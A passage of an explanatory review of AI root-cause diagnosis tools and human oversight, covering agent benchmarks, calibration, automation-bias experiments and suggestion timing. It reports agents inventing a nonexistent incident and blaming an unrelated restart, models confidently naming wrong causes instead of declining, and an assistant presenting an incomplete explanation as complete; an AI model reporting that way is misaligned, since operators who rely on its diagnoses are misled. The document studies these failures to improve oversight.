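Researchers who inject a fault know the right answer, and they tend to choose faults that can be diagnosed. Wang and colleagues discarded 46 of their 800 planned faults that produced no stable or diagnosable symptoms. They kept a case only if the recording contained the evidence needed to solve it, and they gave the agents a list of permitted components and fault types, which makes guessing easier. Riddell and colleagues used one fault at a time. In a working system, two faults may overlap, the decisive measurement may be missing, and no list of possible answers is complete.

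Past incidents make more realistic tests, but suggestions are then judged against the cause someone recorded, which may be wrong. Clark and colleagues found that agents still repaired the system in 22 to 62 per cent of the runs where their diagnosis was wrong, depending on the agent and the conditions. Some agents applied a standard remedy for the symptom, and others corrected themselves as they worked. Similarly, an engineer who infers the cause from whatever she changed just before the system recovered could easily record the wrong one.

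Suppose software agrees with the recorded cause in 80 of 100 incidents, but ten of the records are wrong. The software was right 90 times if it found the true cause in all ten of those incidents, but only 70 times if it agreed with all ten wrong records. Software trained on the same records is likely to repeat their errors, which would put the true figure nearer to 70.

The scoring method can add further error. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from five services run by Microsoft, Google, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that revealed the cause and asked eight language models to infer it from a short description. Like earlier researchers, they scored each answer by how closely its wording or meaning resembled the published cause.

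In July 2022, a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, stopped Google's customers from attaching files to support requests. A model instead attributed the failure to an unspecified fault in the "backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads. This wrong answer scored highly because it described the failed uploads in the same words as the published cause. Published causes often take the form "A happened because of B". The incident description already contains A, so a model's answer can match that part of the published cause without identifying B.

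Tran and colleagues checked 375 answers from three of the models by hand and found that only 26.4 per cent were right and only seven were precise. GPT-4.1 was right in 34 of 125 incidents, or 27 per cent, even though its average score for similarity of meaning was about 80 out of 100 or higher for every service. The models had no telemetry, so a tool connected to the failing system should do better. Tran and colleagues describe their score for the best of five answers as an upper bound, because it assumes someone can reliably pick out the best one. Meta's 42 per cent also depends on the engineer picking out the right answer.

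Most tests also guarantee that there is a fault to find. *Causely* (Dalal, Sara and colleagues, 2026), a small trial of a diagnostic product by the company that sells it, included a system with nothing wrong. Without the product, two of the four agent set-ups invented an incident in response to two of their three questions. One agent, asked for the cause of an incident that didn't exist, blamed a restart that had happened 74 minutes earlier. With the product, one of these two set-ups made no such errors and the other made one. The figures are the seller's own and cover only a few questions, but the test matters because operators often deal with alarms that turn out to be harmless, and a tool that investigates every alarm has to be able to report that nothing is wrong.

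Backtests can also understate how accurate a tool would be in use. Meta's backtest used only what engineers knew when an investigation began, but a tool that runs again as data arrive could improve on its first answer.

### Which models the figures describe

The table shows how much the best results depend on the models and on what the researchers counted as right.

| Study | Models | Best result | What counted as right |
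|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Eleven, including GPT-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | Component and fault type, in one answer |
| Clark and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 72.6% | A written diagnosis that passed a nine-question checklist |
| Riddell and colleagues | Six open models, the newest from 2025 | 36% | Component and fault type, among three answers |
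| Tran and colleagues, hand check | GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | Same meaning as the published cause |

Clark and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that is newer than the GPT-5 in the first row. The two models faced different problems, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the newer one improved. Tran and colleagues scored a newer model, GPT-5.2, for similarity but left it out of the hand check. Stronger models than any in the table came out later in 2026, so current tools may do better than these results. All four studies concern computer services, which have far more past incidents to learn from than a spacecraft or a power plant does.

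### Faults outside the known classes

Thirteen of the 90 live problems involved types of failure missing from earlier benchmarks, such as faulty disks and overloads that persist after their trigger has gone. Without the added disturbances, Claude Code diagnosed 74.5 per cent of the problems taken from earlier benchmarks but 38.5 per cent of the new types. For Codex, the figures were 76.5 and 25.6 per cent. Thirteen problems are too few for precise figures, but all the agents did much worse on them. For the disk fault, Clark and colleagues report that agents blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk.

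Better accuracy may not settle whether these suggestions help or mislead operators, mainly because a larger share of the remaining errors will involve unfamiliar faults as tools get better at diagnosing familiar ones. Each of those errors will come after a long run of good suggestions.

An agent can at least propose any cause it can describe. A classifier can't, because it assigns every case to one of a fixed set of classes. In an invented example, a nuclear plant's software has learned to recognise a broken cooling pipe, a ruptured tube in a steam generator and a broken steam line. One day a relief valve sticks open, a fault that was not in its training data. Coolant escapes, as it would from a broken pipe, but the readings don't fit any of the three classes well. The software calculates that readings like these would occur in 100 of every million pipe breaks, 3 of every million tube ruptures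 and 2 of every million steam line breaks. If it treats the three as equally likely beforehand, its confidence in a broken pipe is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 3 + 2} = 0.95$$

The 95 per cent means only that a broken pipe is the best of three poor explanations. An operator who read it as a 95 per cent chance of a broken pipe might look for a break when closing another valve would stop the leak.

Designers can add a class for unknown faults. Suppose they give it an initial probability of 1 per cent, split the other 99 per cent equally among the three known faults, and assume that 1 per cent of unknown faults would produce readings like these. The calculated probability of an unknown fault is then 74 per cent, and that of a broken pipe falls to about 25 per cent. The assumption about what readings unknown faults would produce is hard to justify, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

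### Confidence and calibration

A confidence score can warn an operator about a doubtful suggestion only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that it matches how often the tool is right. If a tool is calibrated, 70 per cent of the suggestions it makes with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The table compares two hypothetical tools that each made 300 suggestions.

| Stated confidence | Suggestions from each tool | Right, calibrated tool | Right, overconfident tool |
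|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 60 |

If both tools withheld every suggestion with a stated confidence below 90 per cent, operators would see 100 suggestions from each. Accuracy would rise from 70 to 90 per cent for the calibrated tool and from 50 to 60 per cent for the overconfident one. But operators would also lose 120 correct suggestions from the calibrated tool and 90 from the overconfident one. Meta accepted this kind of loss when it withheld low-confidence answers, and described the policy as "sacrificing reach in favor of precision".

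The overconfident tool would be easy to improve once someone had compiled its column of the table, because it could display 60 per cent instead of 90. But calibration alone isn't enough to decide which answers to withhold. A tool that is right half the time and always states 50 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet its scores can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Meta doesn't report how many answers it withheld or how often the rest were right. Grafana's investigator gave its diagnosis a confidence of 0.91 in one incident, but a single incident can't show whether the tool is right in 91 of every 100 such cases. Even 20 incidents would be weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated tool that stated 90 per cent confidence each time would have about a 13 per cent chance of getting four or more wrong.

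Language models also seem to guess when they can't identify the cause. In the hand check by Tran and colleagues, the models named a wrong cause in 260 of 375 cases and declined to name one in only 16. A tool's format can make this worse. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often gave a weak second or third cause because the task required three. A tool that always displays five causes has the same problem.

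Calibration also holds only for the kinds of fault on which it has been measured. The nuclear classifier could be right in 95 of every 100 cases that it scored at 95 per cent, as long as every fault belonged to one of its three classes. But it would give the same score to the stuck valve, which belongs to none of them, so a rule that withheld low-confidence answers would not withhold that wrong answer.

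## Whether operators notice a wrong suggestion

If operators always caught wrong suggestions, the main harm from an imperfect tool would be delay. A wrong suggestion might lengthen a diagnosis from 100 minutes to 120, as in the invented case, but the operator would still reach the right answer.

To recover, an operator has to notice that the suggestion is wrong, find the right answer and still have time to act on it. The pump operator who has read "worn impeller" may see that the low inlet pressure doesn't fit, yet not think of the strainer. Or she may realise the strainer is the cause only after the product has overheated. With an 80 per cent chance of success at each of the three steps, she would recover from 51 per cent of wrong suggestions (0.8 cubed). If an experiment records only the final answer, researchers can't tell a participant who suspected nothing from one who rejected the suggestion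 and then made a different mistake.

### Experienced people and wrong advice

In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

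| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. When the advice was wrong, this group resisted it much better than the others but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

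A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have got 28 of the last 40 mammograms right, or 70 per cent. If the rates in the table apply to those 40, the inexperienced group got about 62 per cent right, the moderately experienced 64 and the very experienced 71. The very experienced radiologists correctly rated five or six of the 12 cases with wrong advice but wrongly rated about five of the 28 with right advice, so overall they did barely better than if they had copied every suggestion.

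The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without the AI, so the size of each effect is unknown. If the inexperienced group would have got 60 per cent right alone, for example, correct advice raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 40.

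The percentages are also weak evidence of how often control room operators would follow bad advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the simulated system was wrong far more often than those in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. Radiologists in the experiment had only the mammogram to judge from. A plant operator can open another plot, call a colleague in the field or wait to see what the pressure does next, but may also have other alarms to deal with. The experiment is still good evidence that specialists can follow bad advice within their own specialty.

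In a smaller study that did include unaided reading, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, Sánchez reports, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent without the AI to 39 per cent with it. These were omission errors, since the AI gave no wrong answer to follow. Eye-tracking data may explain them. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, readers looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. Layton and colleagues found little sign that a suggested route changed which weather displays pilots opened, but a count of opened displays can't detect a shorter look at part of one. The breast-screening researchers deliberately filled their test with AI errors, so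 the size of the fall may not hold in ordinary screening.

Skill may also decline once people have a tool to rely on. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths called adenomas in the bowel. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards. The study had no control group, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain the drop. If skill did decline, an operator who could once catch a tool's mistakes could become worse at it through years of using the tool.

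### Working method

David Woods warned about the operator's role as a filter in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), before any of these systems existed. He described an imaginary but typical diagnostic program that tells the user which data to supply and then offers an answer. The user, who has taken little part in reaching the answer, must accept or reject it and is responsible for the outcome. Woods called filtering out poor answers a "potentially difficult and unsupported task" and noted that little was known about the expertise it required.

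In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians using a program of this kind to troubleshoot equipment. The program went off track when its knowledge base didn't cover the fault, when its instructions were unclear or when the technician had made a mistake earlier. Technicians who had followed the diagnosis actively, with their own ideas about what might be wrong, recovered better than those who had only carried out the program's requests for readings. The active technicians may also have known more about the equipment, so the result doesn't prove that a passive technician would do as well by changing method. But the change would probably help, because a technician with her own explanation can compare it with the program's next request and tell when the request no longer makes sense.

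Woods suggested analysing this filtering with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones from the general readiness to reject them. The usual measure of the ability is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where H is the share of wrong suggestions the operator rejects, F is the share of right suggestions she rejects, and z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. An operator who can't tell right from wrong rejects both at the same rate and has a d′ of zero.

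Suppose an operator receives 100 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong. The table shows three invented ways she might respond.

| Response | Wrong suggestions rejected (of 20) | Right suggestions rejected (of 80) | Total mistakes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 18 | 1.28 |
| More suspicious of everything | 14 | 18 | 24 | 1.28 |
| Better at telling them apart | 14 | 8 | 14 | 1.81 |

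A general warning that the software makes mistakes could move her from the first row to the second, where she would catch four more wrong suggestions but reject ten more right ones. That may still be worthwhile in a power plant, where following a wrong suggestion could damage equipment and rejecting a right one may only cause a delay. She needs better information or knowledge about the particular case to reach the third row.

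Operators can lose trust in an AI without benefiting much from their distrust. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students X-rays along with the output of an AI that was wrong on 9 of 21 examinations. The participants' trust in the AI fell during the study. The AI's feedback improved the qualified radiographers' accuracy except when the AI was wrong, and it did not help the students on X-rays that showed an abnormality. Each participant saw only three examinations and never learned the correct diagnoses, so none had much chance to discover where the AI tended to fail.

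People can also fail to notice that a tool is poor overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it. Sánchez reports that researchers checked the alarm against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so it is hard for any one of them to estimate either figure.

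### Practice with an aid that fails

A more promising remedy is to let operators practise with a tool that makes mistakes. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested this with engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft cabin. When a fault occurred, an aid raised the alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two other tasks, one of which was to record a value every minute.

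All the students had practised finding faults by hand, and all were warned that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid did not respond to two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure that these students knew which faults they had missed. Everyone then worked through 14 faults in 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine correctly, did not respond to the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

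At the first silent fault, 80 per cent of the students who had only received the warning failed to respond before the system reached a critical state, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced failures. The latter group also opened more readings while the aid was quiet, about 19 a minute compared with 14. At the second silent fault, the groups were nearly equal, with 22 and 18 per cent failing to respond. The warned students had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training.

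Practising with missed alarms reduced students' omission errors but not their commission errors. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74 per cent ordered the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each group. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same research group, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail, so training would need to include both missed alarms and false diagnoses.

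Students who checked more tended to make fewer errors. During the first nine faults, students who later rejected the false diagnosis opened 89 per cent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 49 per cent for those who later accepted it. However, about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had just opened every reading that contradicted the false diagnosis. They may have misread the data or been too committed to the diagnosis to give the contradiction enough weight. Either way, making the readings easier to reach wouldn't have helped them.

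The experiment included only one false diagnosis and followed the training immediately, so it doesn't show how long the training's effect lasts. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals. This is compatible with the experiment's results if "prevent" means "eliminate". Practice with false diagnoses can make people check more, but some will still accept a wrong answer.

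The kind of help an aid provides also matters. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments. As software took over more of the work, people usually performed better while it worked properly and worse when it failed. The losses were most likely once the software moved from analysing information to helping select an action. Suggesting a related variable is a form of analysis, while recommending a repair helps select an action. A suggested cause is close to the boundary between the two, because a diagnosis such as "clogged strainer" practically determines the repair. The life-support aid went further and listed the repair steps, which may be one reason so many students followed its false diagnosis.

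### Advice from language models

A language model can generate as fluent a justification for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a language model's suggestions. The researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions that one group saw for three of the cases, while the other group saw the originals. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, but those with the faulty suggestions still reasoned less accurately. The training didn't prevent the harm, though it may have reduced it, which the trial couldn't test without an untrained group.

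Physicians also struggle to benefit when a model is right. In another trial in the same review, 50 physicians diagnosed complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians would probably have done better by adopting its answers, but they had no easy way to know that. Some may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, though the trial didn't test either explanation.

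Neither trial involved an operator and a live system, but a case study of on-call engineers is closer. In *ARGUS*, Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026) built an assistant that investigates alerts from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The assistant uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to query the live system, then posts a probable cause, the evidence and recommended fixes in the team's chat channel. It can read data but can't change anything.

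Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test system. They report that ARGUS named the correct cause every time, though they scored two of the ten diagnoses as only partly correct. They then interviewed six engineers at one company and showed each some of ARGUS's reports. All six relied on the diagnosis to form their first explanation but questioned the recommended fixes. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". The researchers write that engineers verify each proposed command before running it.

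That habit is a useful safeguard, but the study didn't measure it. The engineers were commenting on reports in an interview, and the tool came from within their own organisation, which may have made them kinder to it. They were also suspicious of the fixes but largely trusted the diagnosis. That trust was mostly deserved in these reports, so the interviews can't show whether the engineers would have caught a plainly wrong diagnosis. An engineer who checks only that a command is safe and suits the stated cause could still approve a harmless repair for a fault that doesn't exist.

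Some weaknesses in the reports were hard to see without practical experience. After two raters scored the reports, a practising engineer reviewed the scores and lowered several that both raters had agreed on. In one case, the recommended command searched Amazon's store of software images for an image from a different store. In another, the diagnosis named the failing program but missed a reference in its configuration.

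One of the six engineers described a real incident in which a job failed because the system couldn't fetch the software image it needed. ARGUS reported this correctly, but the root cause was an automatic clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account that had deleted the image, and ARGUS had no access to that account. Nothing in ARGUS's report indicated that the explanation was incomplete. A reader had to know which parts of the system ARGUS couldn't access to realise there was more to find.

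The engineers estimated that ARGUS would save them two to five minutes on routine Kubernetes problems and 20 to 30 minutes on problems with an unfamiliar messaging system. An engineer who had joined three months earlier said that a report on that system helped them understand enough to take the next step. These are opinions rather than measured times, but they suggest that operators gain the most from help with the systems they know least, where they are also least able to recognise a mistake.

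### The cost of checking

How often people catch errors also depends on what it takes to check. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online participants ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and participants had to decide whether it was correct. They caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77 per cent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of the errors that they could see only by understanding the reporting rules.

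Participants spent 55 seconds on correct suggestions and 54 on incorrect ones. If they had noticed the errors and stopped to investigate, the incorrect suggestions should have taken longer. Their later answers were also no different whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect. The students in the life-support simulation did learn from failures, but the experimenter had told them which faults they had missed. People may need to know that a suggestion was wrong before they can learn from it.

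Having to find the right answer can discourage people from reporting a wrong one. In one study, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and this group rejected fewer suggestions. Their overall accuracy didn't fall, because they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. In signal detection terms, the extra work made them less willing to reject suggestions but no worse at telling right from wrong. An operator who rejects a suggested cause is in a similar position, since she then has to find the real cause herself.

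Participants who disliked AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions. But four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the score were wrong, so suspicion helped more than it usually would. With a tool that is right nine times in ten, the same attitude could make people less accurate.

It can be reasonable to skip a check that takes too long. Suppose p is the chance that a suggestion is wrong, r is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the time lost by acting on a wrong suggestion, and c is the time the check takes. If time is the only concern, the check is worthwhile when

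$$p \times r \times L > c$$

Suppose the pump operator would lose 240 minutes if the wrong part were replaced, the software is wrong one time in five, and a check would reveal 90 per cent of its errors. Checking then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 240 = 43 minutes, before subtracting the time the check takes. If the suggestion links to a plot of the inlet pressure, she can check it in a minute and should always do so. If testing it would take an hour of new investigation, she would save time on average by accepting it.

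If the tool improves until it is wrong only once in 250 cases, the expected saving falls to about 52 seconds, and even the one-minute check takes longer than the time it is expected to save. Operators who respond sensibly to a more accurate tool will therefore check less and be less prepared for the errors that remain. The calculation changes if a wrong repair could injure someone or destroy the pump, because L is then far larger than 240 minutes. But an operator with ten minutes before the product overheats can't carry out an hour-long check, however valuable it would be.

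Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking could explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with diagnosis. A doctor can examine a marked spot on an image in moments, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the emissions experiment.

Designers can make suggestions easier to check by linking each claim to the data behind it. ARGUS already labels the source of each piece of evidence, and some of the engineers asked for links from the names in the report to the relevant plots. A link helps only if it leads to data that could contradict the suggestion, such as the inlet pressure when the suggested cause is a worn impeller.

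## Whether operators should judge before they see the suggestion

The technicians who coped best with a faulty diagnostic program were those with their own ideas about what was wrong. This suggests that operators should record what they think before the software shows them its answer. Their first idea would then be their own, and they could compare the software's answer with it.

The objection to having operators judge first is that people also anchor on their own ideas. A pump operator who replaced an impeller last month may suspect the impeller again within seconds, then spend twenty minutes on vibration data. By the time she sees the suggestion "clogged strainer", she may be unwilling to start again. On this view, suggestions should come before she has put any effort into her own explanation. We can't tell from the flight-planning experiments which view is right, because the proposed routes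 varied along with the timing of the suggestions.

### Judging before a wrong suggestion

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 members of the Spanish public to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. Its ratings matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Seventy-six people saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other 74 gave their own verdict first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

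In the third case, 66.2 per cent of the people who judged first gave the correct verdict, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the wrong rating. The people who judged first had received no advice when they gave that verdict. The comparison therefore shows how much a wrong rating harms people's judgement, but not whether judging first protects them once they see the rating.

The next step of the experiment does test this. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, only 43.2 per cent chose the correct answer. In the other group, 34.2 per cent did so at the same step, and the difference could easily be due to chance. At least 17 people abandoned a correct verdict.

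Only ten of the 74 people who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI, though. Another 32 were correct, and the remaining 32 chose "medium", the only other option. An operator in the same position might not replace the wrong part, but she could lose time because she no longer trusted a correct diagnosis.

In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, wrong AI ratings again made later verdicts less accurate. But when people could see the AI's rating, 31.3 per cent of those who had judged first were correct in all three cases with wrong advice, compared with 29.5 per cent of those who had not.

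Agudo and colleagues also summarise two experiments with results more favourable to judging first. In one, participants looked for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, though they still followed some of its errors. In the other, people estimated how likely defendants were to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing the software's estimate and another after.

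### Reading the evidence first

Looking at the evidence before the suggestion is a weaker requirement than writing down a diagnosis. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (September 2026) varied the order in which 278 online participants read about Amazon products, such as a camera and a dog leash. Everyone read the product description first. Some then read an AI summary of customer reviews, followed by four of the reviews themselves, and the rest read the reviews before the summary. All participants rated the product after each step.

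According to the researchers' statistical model, the summary moved people's attitude to a product by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, but by only 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants also underestimated the summaries' influence. The summary moved their ratings more than the reviews did in about 28 per cent of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16 per cent.

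The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show which order led to better judgements. It may also be reasonable for a late summary to have less effect, because it adds little for someone who has just read several of the reviews. The result supports showing an operator the telemetry before the suggestion. It doesn't support making her commit to a diagnosis first, because both groups gave ratings at every step.

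### Suggestions before the search begins

The best evidence for showing suggestions early comes from general practitioners (GPs), Britain's family doctors. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) starts from earlier findings that doctors think of a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient. These first ideas determine what they ask and how they interpret the answers. A program that waits for the doctor to enter her findings may therefore receive only the information that fits the diagnosis she already favours. Operators could cause the same problem when they choose which readings to give a diagnostic tool.

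In the trial, 297 GPs diagnosed nine computer-simulated patients who had chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. In every case, a more common illness could explain some of the symptoms. One patient had ovarian cancer, for example, which a GP could mistake for irritable bowel syndrome. The researchers assigned each GP at random to one of three groups:

| Group | What the GP saw | Correct diagnoses |
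|---|---|---|
| Control | No suggestions | 63% |
| Early | A list of possible diagnoses, after reading why the patient had come but before asking any questions | 69% |
| Late | After giving a first diagnosis, a list of those that the GP's questions had not yet ruled out | 65% |

The early group's improvement over the control group was statistically significant and amounted to one more correct diagnosis for about every 17 patients. The researchers found no increase in the time GPs took or the number of questions they asked. The late group's improvement was not statistically significant.

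That doesn't establish that early suggestions are better than late ones. The trial reports no direct test of the difference between the two groups, and the uncertainty in each figure is about as large as the four-point gap between them. The late group also saw shorter, individually tailored lists, so timing wasn't the only difference.

A more realistic follow-up had no group that saw the suggestions late. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017), 34 GPs saw actors playing patients. The GPs diagnosed 49.5 per cent of the cases correctly with their usual software and 58.3 per cent with a tool that listed possible diagnoses as soon as they entered the reason for the visit. The session with the tool always came second, so practice might have helped, although the GPs did not improve significantly within either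 session.

*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* (Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues, 2021) compared early and late use directly. The researchers recruited 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising physicians to use Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses. Some could use it after reading only the patient's main complaint, and others after reading all the information. The researchers expected early use to help most, according to the study's entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*. But they found that the program led participants to consider more diagnoses and made a correct one more likely whether they used it early or late.

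### Possibilities and verdicts

The GPs received lists of 17 diagnoses on average, in random order, and the correct one was always among them. Such a list reminds a doctor of illnesses she might have forgotten, but gives her no reason to favour one over the rest. In Agudo and colleagues' experiments, participants saw a single verdict, which did harm when it was wrong.

The two views may be compatible, because a list of possibilities can widen the operator's search at the start without choosing an answer for her, whereas a single named cause gives her something specific to anchor on. If so, designers could show the list early and hold back the named cause until she has formed her own view.

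But the experiments don't isolate the effect of a list. The GPs' lists always included the correct diagnosis, while the harmful verdict was false. A list of 17 faults that omitted the clogged strainer could also mislead the pump operator if she assumed it was complete. To separate these effects, researchers would need to vary the timing, form and correctness of suggestions in the same experiment.

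Lists may also be easier to accept after users have formed their own ideas, because they can add to those ideas without giving them up. In *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, medical students and doctors recorded a plan for each case before consulting the Isabel reminder system. They then added at least one important diagnosis in 94 of 751 cases (12.5 per cent) and deleted none that was clinically significant. But the late advice also did some harm, because they sometimes dropped important tests from their plans.

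### When people don't revise their first judgement

Operators can anchor on their own first judgement once they have recorded it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked them to check each one for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw an AI's assessments from the start. The other eight recorded provisional answers first.

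The radiologists who judged first changed only 5 per cent of the answers that differed from the AI's. Overall, judging first made little difference. Final answers matched the AI's 91 per cent of the time when radiologists saw its assessments at once and 89 per cent when they judged first. Accuracy was 91 per cent and 90 per cent respectively. Most of the findings were absent from most of the X-rays, so high agreement was easy to reach. The difference was larger when the AI reported that a finding was present. Radiologists who saw this at once agreed 71 per cent of the time, while those who judged first agreed 65 per cent of the time.

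The AI alone was 94 per cent accurate, so the radiologists who judged first would have done better by following it more often. They also rated it useful for 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people dislike reopening a task they have just completed. If an operations team showed suggestions only after operators had made their own judgement, the operators might stop reading them.

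Whether judging first improves accuracy depends partly on how often the software is right. On findings where the researchers expected experts to agree, radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once scored 2 points higher when it was correct (96 against 94 per cent) and 4 points lower when it was wrong (62 against 66). Both differences could be due to chance. If they were real and p were the share of correct AI answers, showing the answer at once would improve average accuracy when

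$$2p > 4(1-p)$$

This is true for any AI that is right more than two thirds of the time. But for findings that would need urgent care, the order made almost no difference to how often radiologists agreed with the AI's reports, perhaps because they examined the images more carefully.

People may make better use of advice that comes after their own judgement if the software helps them compare the two. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning, Chen and colleagues, reports a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a language model assessed each case independently, and the model then wrote a synthesis showing where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI's opinion came first, 82 per cent when it came second and 75 per cent with conventional resources. Judging first therefore preserved most of the benefit, but the trial didn't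 test the effect of the synthesis separately.

### What a first judgement costs in operations

None of these experiments involved an operator with a live fault, so applying their results to control rooms is an inference. The main difference is that a patient's X-ray doesn't change while the radiologist thinks. A rule that makes the pump operator finish her own diagnosis first could use up eight of the ten minutes she has before the product overheats.

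In the formaldehyde experiment, operators with suggestions took their first step on one fault nearly three minutes sooner than those without. If the software had waited for operators to diagnose the fault themselves before showing its suggestions, they might have lost most of that advantage. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in both groups, but they had to answer the same 33 questions whether or not they could see the AI's assessments. Writing a full diagnosis would be extra work for an operator.

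The pump example can show how the costs and benefits compare. As before, suppose the software is wrong one time in five and a wrong diagnosis costs 240 minutes. Suppose also that judging first makes the operator 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the software is wrong, the difference in Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, but 2 points less likely when it is right, as with the radiologists. The average saving, before counting the time she spends on her first judgement, is

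$$0.2 \times 0.09 \times 240 - 0.8 \times 0.02 \times 240 \approx 0.5 \text{ minutes}$$

Judging first would save her time overall if it took half a minute, but not if it took eight minutes. If the software were right 95 per cent of the time, judging first would add about 3.5 minutes on average, even if the judgement itself took no time. These figures combine two uncertain differences from unrelated tasks, so they only illustrate how to weigh the time saved against the time lost. The case for judging first is stronger when a wrong repair could destroy the pump.

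### A one-line hypothesis while the software runs

A possible compromise is to ask the operator for a one-line judgment while the software is still searching. For the pump, she might type "impeller? check inlet pressure". The Amazon assistant typically took 36 seconds to comment, so a line that takes 20 seconds to write would often cause no delay.

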